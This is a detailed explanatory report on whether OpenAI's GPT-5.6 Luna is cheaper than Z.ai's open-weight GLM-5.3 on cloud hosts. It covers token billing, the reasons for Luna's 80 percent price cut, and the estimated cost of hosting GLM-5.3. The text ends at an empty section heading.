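# OpenAI's claim that its Luna model is cheaper than Chinese open-weight models on cloud platforms

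## What Friar said and the terms needed to test it

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told an investor conference that Luna, then the company's cheapest model, costs less to use than GLM-5.3 does through a cloud provider. OpenAI sells businesses access to its models and charges by the amount of text the models read and write. GLM-5.3 comes from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anyone may download and run it, and buyers generally expect models of that kind to be the cheap option.

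### The remark and its date

Friar spoke at Goldman Sachs's Communacopia + Technology Conference in San Francisco. She said that for a customer who deploys Luna and compares it with GLM-5.3, "for example, on a cloud layer, we are cheaper." The quote comes from the Reuters story *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source* (Hu, 2026).

Friar made the claim in a talk mostly about selling to large companies. She described OpenAI's push into chip design, life sciences and financial services, and its experiments with charging for business results instead of usage. She also mentioned a recent 80 percent cut in Luna's price. Forlini reported in *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (2026) that the cut had already helped persuade the coding company Replit to adopt the model. Hu attributed the aggressive pricing to competition from Chinese open-weight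 models and from Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival.

Friar almost certainly spoke on Tuesday 8 September, although Hu's story, datelined that day, says she spoke on Monday. Monday was the Labor Day holiday in the United States, and Goldman Sachs scheduled the conference for 8 to 11 September, with sessions starting at about 7:30 on Tuesday morning. The photograph published with the story is time-stamped at the equivalent of 5:43 pm on Tuesday in San Francisco, which fits a report filed the same day. "Monday" appears to be a mistake that other outlets then copied. An error of one day makes little difference to the prices, though an error of a few weeks would.

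Hu does not specify a workload for the comparison, name a cloud provider or quote a price for either model. Friar may have given some of these details before or after the quoted sentence, but none of the press accounts cites a transcript or recording, so the claim rests on that one sentence.

### Three versions of the claim

Friar compared two named models, Luna and GLM-5.3, and specified one way of obtaining GLM-5.3. She stated the claim without "may" or "can". The phrase "for example" hints at a wider claim because it presents GLM-5.3 as one case among several, but Friar named no others.

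Reuters' paraphrase, just above the quotation, makes a weaker but broader claim. Hu wrote that Luna "could be cheaper" for a customer than getting one of the "Chinese open-source alternatives" from a cloud company. This is weaker because "could be" is true if Luna is cheaper for some customers on some jobs, and broader because it covers every Chinese open-source model, not only Z.ai's. Hu may have been softening the quoted sentence or summarising other things Friar said.

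Headlines left out both the hedge and the two models being compared. Reuters wrote in its headline that OpenAI was touting a "cost advantage over open-source", without mentioning China, and opened its story by saying that the company was undercutting open-source rivals in general. In Pakistan, The News International's *OpenAI pushes specialized AI into chip design* (2026) repeated that opening line without naming GLM-5.3. In China, 中财网 ran the headline *OpenAI CFO：部署我们比中国开源模型更划算* (2026), or roughly "OpenAI CFO: deploying us is a better deal than Chinese open-source models".

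Another Chinese account changed the claim's scope and shifted its subject from price to value. According to 东方财富网's *直面 “性价比之战”！OpenAI或调整定价策略 降价迎战开源模型* (2026), Friar believes that OpenAI's models no longer have an obvious disadvantage against Chinese ones in *xingjiabi*, the ratio of performance to price. A model can cost less and still be poor value if it performs badly enough.

The two Chinese translations also disagree about which model Friar placed "on a cloud layer". 中财网 attached the phrase to GLM-5.3, while 东方财富网 attached it to Luna. The English sentence allows either reading. Hu's paraphrase supports 中财网's reading, which also makes better sense of the remark because it compares OpenAI's price for Luna with a cloud provider's price for GLM-5.3.

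### The models and their makers

OpenAI sold its GPT-5.6 generation in three tiers, named Sol, Terra and Luna in descending order of capability and price. In *Small Models Have Arrived*, the software entrepreneur French-Owen (2026) groups Sol with Anthropic's Fable 5 among "the most expensive and capable models", which he recommends for writing code. Luna is for "cost-sensitive, high-volume workloads", according to OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-5.6 Luna*. It corresponds roughly to the "nano" models of earlier GPT-5 families, and it accepts text and images and produces text. In this report, "Luna" means GPT-5.6 Luna, the version on sale when Friar spoke, not the later GPT-6 Luna.

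Luna is the bottom tier, but it can do more than trivial jobs. French-Owen used it to answer research questions that involved searching thousands of emails, at a cost of tens of cents. In another test, the model researched a person online and built them a page of the day's news. This cost about 10 cents on average, compared with about a dollar for the previous generation of mid-priced models. French-Owen rated the results "pretty decent". These are one user's trials, not a benchmark, but they give a rough idea of the costs.

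Z.ai is the international name of Zhipu, a Chinese developer whose shares trade in Hong Kong. Its flagship model in August 2026 was GLM-5.3, which is easy to confuse with the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Friar did not mention the smaller model, so her comparison was between OpenAI's cheapest tier and a rival's best model. That comparison is legitimate, since a buyer may well be choosing between those two, but it makes Luna's lower price much less surprising than the headlines suggest.

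### Open weights, open source and hosts

A language model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. OpenAI keeps Luna's weights private. Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 under a licence that lets others run the model on their own machines, which makes it an open-weight model. The press often calls such models "open-source". In software, that term means that the publisher releases the source code so that others can study, change and rebuild the program. The equivalent for a model would include the training code and a proper account of the training data, which many developers of open-weight models do not release. The distinction matters little for price, because a company needs only the weights and permission to use them to run the model and charge for it.

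The weights may be free to download, but running a flagship model requires a group of expensive chips, electricity, and engineers to keep the service up. The chips cost their owner money even when no requests arrive. Most companies use a host, a business that runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. Friar did not define "cloud layer", but the term most naturally refers to hosts. A company with enough steady demand could also rent or buy chips and run GLM-5.3 itself, at a cost that depends on how busy it keeps the chips. Friar's claim, on the usual reading, does not cover that case.

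OpenAI sets the price of Luna, while several hosts can offer GLM-5.3, each with its own costs and margins, so the same weights can have different prices at different hosts. OpenAI and the hosts publish list prices, which don't include any discounts that large customers negotiate. Two companies using the same model may therefore pay quite different amounts, and outsiders can check only the list prices.

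### How a bill adds up

Hosts and developers bill by the token, a unit of text that may be a whole word or part of one and averages about three quarters of a word in English. They usually set three prices, each quoted per million tokens.

The input price covers text the customer sends, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. The output price covers text the model generates. Output costs more because a model can process a long input largely in parallel but must write its answer one token at a time, with a new round of computation for each. The cached input price applies when a request begins with text the model has recently processed. This price is much lower because the host can reuse the saved results of the earlier computation. The discount matters a lot for AI agents, programs in which a model works through a job in many steps and typically receives the whole history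 again at each step.

On 7 August 2026, a month before Friar's talk, OpenAI listed Luna's prices per million tokens as $0.20 for input, $0.02 for cached input and $1.20 for output. Terra cost ten times as much in all three categories. Suppose a company uses Luna to fix a bug in a program. The model rereads 70,000 cached tokens of code and earlier discussion, reads 20,000 tokens of new test results, and writes 10,000 tokens.

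| Kind of token | Number | Luna's price per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 70,000 | $0.02 | $0.0014 |
| Input | 20,000 | $0.20 | $0.0040 |
| Output | 10,000 | $1.20 | $0.0120 |
| Total | 100,000 | | $0.0174 |

The job costs 1.74 cents, and output accounts for more than two thirds of that despite being only a tenth of the tokens. At the same proportions, a million tokens would cost 17.4 cents. Analysts call this a blended price because it combines the prices of cached input, input and output in a stated mix, here 7:2:1. A blended price is convenient for comparing models, but it holds only for that mix. If nothing were cached, the company would pay the full input price on 90,000 tokens, and the job would cost 3 cents.

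OpenAI has two further charges that the headline price leaves out. Storing text in the cache costs 25% more than ordinary input, which would add a tenth of a cent to the job above if all the new test results went into the cache. When a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the entire request, so sending Luna 300,000 tokens of new documents costs 12 cents instead of 6.

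Reasoning effort can change the bill more than either. This setting, which runs from low to max, controls how much working a model generates before it answers. Luna, like most recent models, can generate such working, and OpenAI bills it as output even though the customer may never read it. If a higher setting led Luna to write 40,000 tokens instead of 10,000 on the job in the table, the charge would rise from 1.7 cents to 5.3 cents with no change in any listed price. Models also differ in how many tokens they use on the same problem and in how they divide the same text into tokens, so a lower price per token does not guarantee a lower bill.

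### What decides the claim

Testing the claim first requires choosing which host's GLM-5.3 price to compare with Luna's. "On a cloud layer, we are cheaper" could mean that Luna is cheaper than GLM-5.3 on the average host, on the large cloud company a customer already uses, or on every host on the market. The unqualified claim is justified only if Luna is cheaper than GLM-5.3 on every host, so a single host with a lower price than Luna's would disprove it.

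The comparison also depends on the mix of tokens. Luna's price per million tokens ranges from 2 cents, if they are all cached input, to $1.20, if they are all output. Hosts set different ratios between their prices for uncached input, cached input and output than OpenAI does. A host that gives little or no discount on cached input will compare far worse with Luna on a long agent job than on a batch of short, unrelated questions. Friar's claim is safest if Luna is lower on all three prices, because then no mix can make Luna more expensive.

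Quality is harder to compare. French-Owen praised Luna highly but also described GLM-5.3 as a new option "at the Pareto frontier", meaning that no rival beat it on both capability and cost. GLM-5.3 could be the better purchase even if Luna is cheaper. In an invented example, a model that costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 4 cents per success, while one that costs 3 cents per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs about 3.3 cents per success. The useful measure is cost per task, the average cost of all the tokens a model uses to attempt one task in a fixed set of tests, considered together with its success rate.

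The last term to settle is which Chinese model to compare with Luna. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's flagship, is one of many open-weight models from China, and flagships are seldom their makers' cheapest models. If another Chinese model does comparable work for less than Luna, the headlines about open-source rivals are wrong even if Friar's sentence about GLM-5.3 is right.

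## How OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 percent

Friar's remark relied on a price that was less than six weeks old. Luna had cost five times as much until 30 July 2026, and OpenAI attributed the cut to cheaper ways of running its models. Whether that explanation is right matters to buyers, because a price based on lower costs is more likely to last than one OpenAI subsidises to win customers.

### The price before and after

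OpenAI initially priced Luna at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, with a 90 percent discount on cached input, according to the 26 June preview quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The model became generally available on 9 July, according to the forum notice *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*.

Three weeks later, in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI lowered the two prices to $0.20 and $1.20. A table in the forum post *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna* shows that cached input fell from $0.10 to $0.02. All three prices fell by 80 percent, so the cost of any mix of tokens did too. The bug-fixing job that costs 1.74 cents at the new prices would have cost 8.7 cents at the old ones.

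Price cuts often come months after a model's launch, as Axios noted in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, but this one came after three weeks. OpenAI cut Terra's price by only 20 percent and left Sol's unchanged, so Luna went from a fifth of Sol's price to a twenty-fifth. OpenAI said the changes would start to reach AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the same day. That means Luna is also sold through at least one cloud company, although Friar was probably not referring to those sales.

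Luna had not been especially cheap at launch, even among American models. Its input tokens cost the same as those of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, and its output tokens cost a dollar more per million. Willison noted that after the cut, Luna was also cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

### The savings OpenAI described

OpenAI described the engineering a day before the cut, in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). Most of it concerns inference, the work of running a trained model to answer requests, which is done on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips. The cost of a token is roughly the hourly cost of the chips divided by the number of tokens they handle in an hour. If chips that cost $100 an hour generate 100 million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost $1. If better software raises the output to 115 million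 tokens, the cost falls to 87 cents.

One way to get more tokens is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that carry out the model's arithmetic on a GPU. A poorly arranged kernel leaves the chip idle while data moves in and out of memory, or while one part of a calculation waits for another. OpenAI had Sol look for work the chips could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, and then rewrite the kernels accordingly. A checking tool helped engineers confirm the new code still gave the right answers. OpenAI says this and related kernel work reduced the cost of serving the model by 20 percent.

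Load balancing decides which machine handles each request. If too many requests go to one machine, customers wait while chips elsewhere sit idle. It also helps to send a request to a machine that still holds the saved computation from earlier in the conversation, because that machine doesn't have to process that part again. OpenAI balances load between regions, between copies of the model in a cluster, and between the chips that together run one copy. Sol analysed real traffic, found imbalances that engineers had overlooked and tested new routing rules. OpenAI says the improvements "dramatically reduced" its costs but doesn't say by how much.

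Speculative decoding speeds up the slowest part of the work, generating the answer one token at a time. Normally, the chips must read the model's weights from memory again for each new token, which takes longer than the arithmetic. With speculative decoding, a much smaller draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the proposed tokens up to the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. If the draft model proposes four tokens and the large model accepts three, one pass of the large model produces four tokens instead of one. Rejected tokens waste computation, so the gain in speed depends on how well the draft model predicts the large model's output. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the size and structure of its own draft model, and OpenAI reports that token generation became more than 15 percent more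 efficient.

OpenAI also tuned its servers for different kinds of work. The best settings for reading a long document work poorly for writing a long answer, and engineers had relied on rules of thumb because there were too many combinations to try. With Sol's help, they could test settings against real workloads. OpenAI does not say how much this saved.

Unlike these other changes, context management mostly reduces the number of tokens a job needs. OpenAI's agent products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, run the model inside a program called a harness, which sends it requests and carries out its instructions. The harness now leaves out tool descriptions until the model needs them, and by default it cuts off any tool's output at 10,000 tokens. It also adds new material only at the end of the conversation, so the earlier text stays identical from one step to the next and more of it can come from the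 cache.

Those savings have little to do with the list price. A company that buys Luna by the token and runs it in its own harness does not get them automatically. If it does use fewer tokens, it pays less even when the price per token stays the same. Caching doesn't explain the cut either, since cached input cost a tenth of the ordinary input price both before and after 30 July.

### Whether the savings add up to 80 percent

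OpenAI has published two figures that bear directly on the cost of a token, and together they fall far short of the price cut. A 20 percent saving leaves 0.80 of the old cost. A 15 percent gain in efficiency means that the same money produces 1.15 times as many tokens, so the cost of each falls to 1/1.15 of what it was. Combining them gives

0.80 / 1.15 ≈ 0.70

or about 70 percent of the old cost. Luna's price fell to 20 percent of the old price.

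| Price per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna at launch, 9 July 2026 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 |
| Luna if the price had followed the two published savings | $0.70 | $0.07 | $4.17 |
| Luna from 30 July 2026 | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 |

The cost would have to fall by another 71 percent to get from the second row to the third. The estimate of 0.70 may also overstate the savings. It counts the two savings separately, but "end-to-end" serving cost could already include some of the gain from better drafting. It also applies the 15 percent to every token, although speculative decoding speeds up only output. The estimate could instead understate the savings, since OpenAI says "more than" 15 percent, but even a gain of 25 percent would lower the combined figure only to 0.64.

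It isn't clear that either figure describes Luna. OpenAI gives the 20 percent for "the model" without saying which one, and the draft model that Sol improved was Sol's own. If the same savings had reached all three models and OpenAI had simply passed them on, the three prices would have fallen by similar proportions. Instead, on 30 July, Luna's price fell by 80 percent, the third model's fell by 20 percent, and Sol's did not change. Perhaps the engineering helped the smallest model far more than the others, but OpenAI has not said so.

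OpenAI cut Sol's price three weeks later. The forum announcement by VeitB (2026), *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol*, described a three-month reduction from 21 August, and a reply listed the new prices as $4 for input, $0.40 for cached input and $20 for output. These prices make Sol 29 percent cheaper in the 7:2:1 mix, almost exactly the reduction the two published savings would produce. This may be a coincidence, but it gives an idea of what a price cut about as large as the stated savings looks like, and Luna's 80 percent cut was much larger.

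OpenAI never claimed that the two figures add up to 80 percent. It said it was "passing those gains on" and that the new prices reflected years of improvements in how it builds and serves models. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported in *OpenAI減價丨下調兩款AI模型價格 最多減80%* that OpenAI attributed part of the reduction to efficiency.

### Savings without a published figure

Load balancing and server tuning could account for some of the gap, and there is some evidence that OpenAI also made a bigger saving it did not announce. In June 2026 its engineers told colleagues that they had found a way to more than halve the cost of inference, according to an unnamed person cited in *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* (Palazzolo, 2026). When they applied the new methods to ChatGPT for visitors without an account, the number of GPUs needed to serve them fell at one point to a couple of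 hundred. Palazzolo could not establish what the methods were, and noted that these visitors probably use ChatGPT little.

If the reported halving applied to Luna and came on top of the two published savings, the cost would fall to about 35 percent of its old level. Load balancing and tuning would then have to cut the remaining cost by another 43 percent to match the 80 percent price cut. That is possible, but only if the savings are all independent of each other, and the unexplained halving may well include some of the same kernel work.

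The timing is also a problem for this explanation, because OpenAI's engineers were discussing the saving in June, before Luna went on sale at $1. If OpenAI was already using it for Luna by 9 July, it made the launch more profitable but does not explain why costs fell afterwards. The same is true of the "years of improvements". Lower costs from a saving can explain the price cut only if OpenAI first applied that saving to Luna during those three weeks in July.

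Adding speculative decoding to a model that lacks it could save much more than 15 percent. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the technique cuts cost per token by a factor of roughly three to five. That alone might close the gap if Luna had gained the technique in July, but OpenAI described an improvement to Sol's existing draft model, and there is no sign that Luna launched without one.

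OpenAI's own chip is easier to rule out as a cause of the price cut, because it was not yet in production. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced Jalapeño, a processor built for inference, on 24 June 2026, five weeks before the cut. They said it would do more work for the same electricity, but only engineering samples existed then, running models in a laboratory. Two months later, according to *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to begin deploying it "by the end of the year".

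Jalapeño was therefore not serving customers when OpenAI cut Luna's price, or when Friar spoke in September. Shan and colleagues reported in August that Sol was running on Nvidia GPUs, and expected Jalapeño production to grow gradually over 2027, with most of the output late in the year. In early December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy Data Center* described negotiations over a site for about 300 megawatts of the chips. OpenAI may have set Luna's price with cheaper chips in mind, but Jalapeño cannot have lowered the cost of running Luna that summer.

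### The launch price and the nano tier

The gap shrinks if Luna was overpriced at launch. OpenAI's documentation placed Luna in its old "nano" tier before the cut. *GPT 5.6 release* (ndurner, 2026) copies that wording in notes dated 9 July, when Luna still cost $1 for input and $6 for output. The same documentation page lists GPT-5.4 nano, an earlier model in that tier, at $0.20 for input, $0.02 for cached input and $1.25 for output.

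Luna's reduced prices are the same as GPT-5.4 nano's for input and cached input, and five cents lower for output. Luna launched at about five times the price of GPT-5.4 nano and came down to the same level three weeks later, so companies already using the older model gained a newer one for about the same price. Luna's own price did fall by 80 percent, but that figure exaggerates how much cheaper OpenAI's smallest models became.

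The match doesn't prove that the launch price was mostly profit. "Roughly corresponds" describes Luna's place in the product range. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so Luna could be larger than GPT-5.4 nano and cost more to run. OpenAI says Luna performs about as well as the leading models of a year earlier, which would have been a reason to try charging more.

If the two published savings are the only ones, and OpenAI at least breaks even at the new price, running Luna originally cost at most about 29 percent of the old price. Luna's gross margin at launch, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of running the model, would then have been at least 71 percent. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* gives 70 to 80 percent as typical for software businesses. It estimated OpenAI's margin at around 30 percent, based on $6 billion in revenue and $4 billion in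 inference costs.

At a 30 percent margin, Luna's input would have cost OpenAI 70 cents per million tokens at launch and about 49 cents after the published savings, well over twice the new price of 20 cents. The reported halving of inference costs would lower that to about 24 cents, still slightly above the new price. But Epoch AI's 30 percent figure covers an earlier period and the whole business, including subscriptions, and the margin on one small model could be very different. A high launch margin remains the simplest explanation for the price cut, though the evidence is indirect, mainly that OpenAI had sold a model of the same tier for a fifth of Luna's launch price.

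### Competition and Altman's offer

OpenAI was discussing lower prices before it released GPT-5.6. On 10 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was considering drastic cuts to win customers from Anthropic, according to a Reuters summary, *OpenAI considers drastic price cuts, anticipating war for users with Anthropic* (Christy, 2026). A day later Bloomberg reported that the discussions were at an early stage and that OpenAI might lower token prices if Anthropic did too (*OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called costs "a huge issue" for business customers and promised them "more value for less spend" (Quartz, 2026).

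Altman went further on 14 July, five days after Luna's release, when he posted on social media that Sol was already "half the price" of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and that OpenAI would be "happy to deliver at one-quarter of the price". Chang (2026), in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*, took this as a sign that OpenAI was ready to cut prices sharply. Fable 5 cost $10 for input and $50 for output, so a quarter of its price would have been $2.50 and $12.50. OpenAI did not price Sol that low, even in August. The post shows that Altman was willing to compete on price that month, but it compared OpenAI's flagship with an American rival, so it is not direct evidence about Luna.

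OpenAI also faced growing pressure from China. Chang noted that Chinese developers had spent much of the year pushing prices down, and that OpenAI's flagship and mid-tier models still cost more than their main Chinese rivals. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In blind tests, developers preferred the website interfaces it built to those of every leading American model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Axios suggested it might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI cut Luna's price two weeks after Kimi K3's release.

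Several outlets linked the cut to this competition. Axios wrote that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put OpenAI and Anthropic under pressure to justify their higher prices. The News International's *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses seek lower AI costs* (2026) described American companies competing with cheaper Chinese rivals for customers worried about costs. The Hong Kong Economic Journal singled out Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the model Friar would name in September. Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* expected open models from the United States to put the same pressure on prices. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode* noted that Microsoft was promoting its own models as a cheaper alternative to OpenAI's.

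These are reasonable inferences from the timing, but none of the reports cites anyone at OpenAI saying that a Chinese model led it to cut Luna's price. The June reports are better evidence of intent because they rely on people familiar with the discussions, who talked about Anthropic. Still, competition, unlike efficiency, explains why OpenAI made its deepest cut at the bottom of the range. Customers looking for a cheap model for simple, high-volume work had the most low-priced alternatives, including Chinese ones.

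It is not known whether OpenAI makes money on Luna at $0.20 and $1.20. The price was not a brief promotion, because OpenAI priced Luna's successor, GPT-6 Luna, even lower in September, at $0.10 and $0.50, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Sol和Luna，API价格降至低价区间挑战DeepSeek* (2026). OpenAI could still be subsidizing the model, since Quartz described both OpenAI and Anthropic as losing large amounts of money, and a company whose investors accept large losses can sell below cost for a long time.

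## What it costs a cloud company to serve GLM-5.3

OpenAI has not disclosed what Luna costs to run, but outsiders can estimate the cost of running GLM-5.3 because anyone can load it onto rented chips and measure its speed. The estimate helps test Friar's claim. A host can't charge less than its costs for long, so hosts are unlikely to undercut Luna if running GLM-5.3 costs them more than Luna's price.

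### The model and its release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. At first only subscribers to its coding plan and users of its coding agent, ZCode, could use it, according to DataNorth's *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai began selling it by the token the following week. It charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, the same as for GLM-5.2, according to Techmeme's *Z.ai prices GLM-5.3 API access at $1.40 per million input tokens*. Cached input cost $0.26 per million tokens.

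Z.ai held back the weights for safety testing because the model had become so good at exploiting software flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The Italian technology firm noze dates the weights' release to 25 August in *GLM-5.3*. Hosts had therefore been able to offer the model, and compete on price, for only two weeks when Friar spoke.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. All the improvement came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. A cloud company already running GLM-5.2 can therefore switch to GLM-5.3 on the same machines, at about the same cost per token.

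The model has 753 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only about 40 billion for each token. This design is called a mixture of experts. According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, 75 of the model's 78 layers each contain 256 small networks called experts, plus one shared expert that handles every token. In each of those 75 layers, a router scores the 256 experts and sends the token to the eight that score highest.

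This reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may use different experts and the host has to keep all 753 billion parameters loaded. GLM-5.3 therefore needs roughly as much computation as a 40-billion-parameter model but almost twenty times as much memory.

### What the licence requires of hosts

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and earlier models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them without paying or asking. GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which keeps most of the MIT text but adds a condition for large hosts. A company that sells models as a service must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially if the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months (quoted in Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#24)*).

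According to noze, the clause doesn't apply when a company builds the model into a specific feature of its own product or relays requests to a copy that someone else hosts. Smaller hosts can run the model and charge for it much as they could under the MIT licence.

No host owes Z.ai a fee under this licence, so it adds no royalty to the price. Kimi K3's licence is stricter, requiring hosts to reach a commercial agreement with Moonshot AI. But GLM-5.3's condition does cover Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the companies most readers will think of when they see "cloud layer", and it exposes them to delay and uncertainty. Brand and Lambert point out that the licence does not define "affiliates", so a small host with a large shareholder may not know whether it needs a review. If a large cloud company decides not to host GLM-5.3 because of the condition, the remaining hosts face less competition.

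### From an hourly bill to a cost per token

Free weights spare a host the expense of training a model, but not the hourly cost of the machines. Spread over the tokens processed in an hour, that cost gives

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machines × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600)

Zhou (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gives a rental price of $8.99 an hour for one B300, a recent Nvidia GPU. For throughput, SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on GB200 NVL72* reports tests in July 2026 on Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. GLM-5, an earlier model of the same size, processed 1,553 tokens per second on each GPU while every user received 50 tokens per second. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Together these figures give

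$8.99 × 1,000,000 / (1,553 × 3,600) ≈ $1.61 per million tokens

The result is approximate because the B300 is slightly newer than the chips in the test. SemiAnalysis calculates a cost of only $0.33 for the same throughput, using what it calls hyperscaler pricing. That implies about $1.85 an hour for each GPU, presumably close to what the largest cloud companies pay to own and run one. The difference between $0.33 and $1.61 comes entirely from the hourly price of the chip. Hosts with long rental contracts probably pay an hourly price somewhere in between.

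Both results assume the machines are always busy. Idle chips still cost money, so selling only half the capacity doubles the cost of each token sold.

| Share of capacity sold | Cost per million tokens at $1.85 an hour | Cost per million tokens at $8.99 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.33 | $1.61 |
| 50% | $0.66 | $3.22 |
| 25% | $1.32 | $6.43 |

Z.ai's list price for the mix of tokens in the test, with nothing cached, averages $1.73 per million. A host paying $1.85 an hour and charging that price covers the cost of its chips once it sells 19 percent of its capacity. A host paying $8.99 has to sell 93 percent, which is hard to do when most customers work during the day.

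Some developers offer discounts to increase use during quiet hours. DeepSeek charges half price off-peak, according to Zhou. With Z.ai's coding subscriptions, use at weekends and in other off-peak hours counts half as much against a customer's quota, according to the company's documentation, also titled *GLM-5.3*.

Luna's list price for the same mix is $0.31 per million tokens, slightly less than the $0.33 it would cost one of the largest cloud companies to serve GLM-5.3 at full capacity. On these figures, such a company could match Luna's price only by selling GLM-5.3 at a loss, even before paying staff. The gap is small, though, and faster software or slower service could close it.

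The comparison also assumes that the 1,553 tokens include input as well as output. They probably do, because SemiAnalysis's dashboard for GLM-5.3 counts total tokens per dollar, and an Nvidia test of GLM-5.3 itself, on a smaller system, produced only about 300 output tokens per second on each GPU. If the 1,553 tokens were all output, the true cost would be about a ninth as much, and hosts could easily undercut Luna.

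### Memory and precision

The memory a host needs depends on how precisely it stores each parameter. BF16 takes two bytes per parameter, FP8 takes one and FP4 takes half a byte. A B300 has 288 GB of memory, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300*, a guide from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models.

| Format | Memory for GLM-5.3's weights | Fewest B300s that can hold them |
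|---|---|---|
| BF16 | about 1,507 GB | 6 |
| FP8 | about 753 GB | 3 |
| FP4 | about 464 GB | 2 |

The FP4 figure is Nvidia's, as reported in overfeed.news' *Z.ai Raises GLM 5.3 Prices on OpenRouter* (2026). It is well above half the FP8 figure, probably because FP4 versions usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision. Hosts need more memory than the table shows because the chips must also hold the saved computation for every conversation in progress.

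Lower precision saves time as well as memory. The chips move fewer bytes for each token, and Nvidia's recent GPUs can do arithmetic directly in FP4.

The saving comes at some risk to accuracy. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a host converting a model to FP4 has to round each weight to the nearest one. A shared scaling factor for each small group of weights keeps the rounding errors down. Most of the remaining errors are tiny, but enough of them together can change which token the model ranks first, and in a long answer one different token can affect everything after it.

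Engineers limit the damage by rounding only the parts that tolerate it best. Helix, a company that sells software for running models privately, tested a version of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash with only the main experts in FP4. The router, the shared experts and the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, stayed in BF16. This version took up 181 GiB instead of 306.

Even so, quality can vary between conversions of the same model. Classmethod, a Japanese engineering firm, got corrupted Japanese characters from one FP4 version of GLM-5.3-Flash and switched to another. The rounding may not have caused this, but the case shows why a buyer should test the version a host runs. Two hosts can both advertise "GLM-5.3" but run it at different precisions, and the cheaper one may be slightly worse.

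### Batch size and promised speed

Hosts keep costs down by processing many customers' requests in batches. Reading the model's weights from memory is slow, and batching lets hosts do it once for several customers instead of separately for each one.

A mixture-of-experts model benefits fully from batching only when the batch is large, because different tokens use different experts. A single token needs 8 of the 256 experts in each layer. If experts were chosen at random for each token, a batch of 32 tokens would use about 163 of them, or 5 per token, which saves little. A batch of 512 would use practically all 256, or only half an expert per token. Popular hosts therefore have a large advantage over small ones, even with identical machines. NVIDIA's *GLM-5 NVFP4* describes a test setup that handles 512 requests at once, or 32 for each GPU that generates text.

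Output can also fall when a batch is too large. Nvidia tested GLM-5.3 on two linked DGX Stations, desk-side computers with one GPU each. With 16 requests at once, the pair produced 607.8 output tokens per second, according to overfeed.news. With 32, output fell to 385 tokens per second, and the average request took seven and a half minutes. At the B300 rental price, the cost would rise from $8.22 to $12.97 per million output tokens, including the cost of processing the input. A likely reason for the slowdown is that the model's weights filled most of the memory and left too little for 32 conversations.

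Larger batches also make each customer wait longer for the next token, so a cloud company that promises a certain speed can put fewer customers on each GPU. Engineers at the Chinese cloud company DaoCloud describe this problem in vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026). They ran GLM-5.2 in FP4 on 24 B300s. Renting those GPUs at the price above would cost $216 an hour, or about $1.9 million a year.

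The team had promised that answers would begin within 2.5 seconds on average and continue at one token every 20 milliseconds. On 16,000-token inputs, their first attempt took almost twice as long per token. They met the target by having four groups of GPUs read customers' prompts and a fifth write the answers, so a long prompt no longer delays another customer's reply.

Customers who can wait are cheaper to serve because the host can hold their jobs for quiet periods and run them in large batches. Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* lists the model at half the real-time price for jobs that may take up to 24 hours.

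### Caching and long conversations

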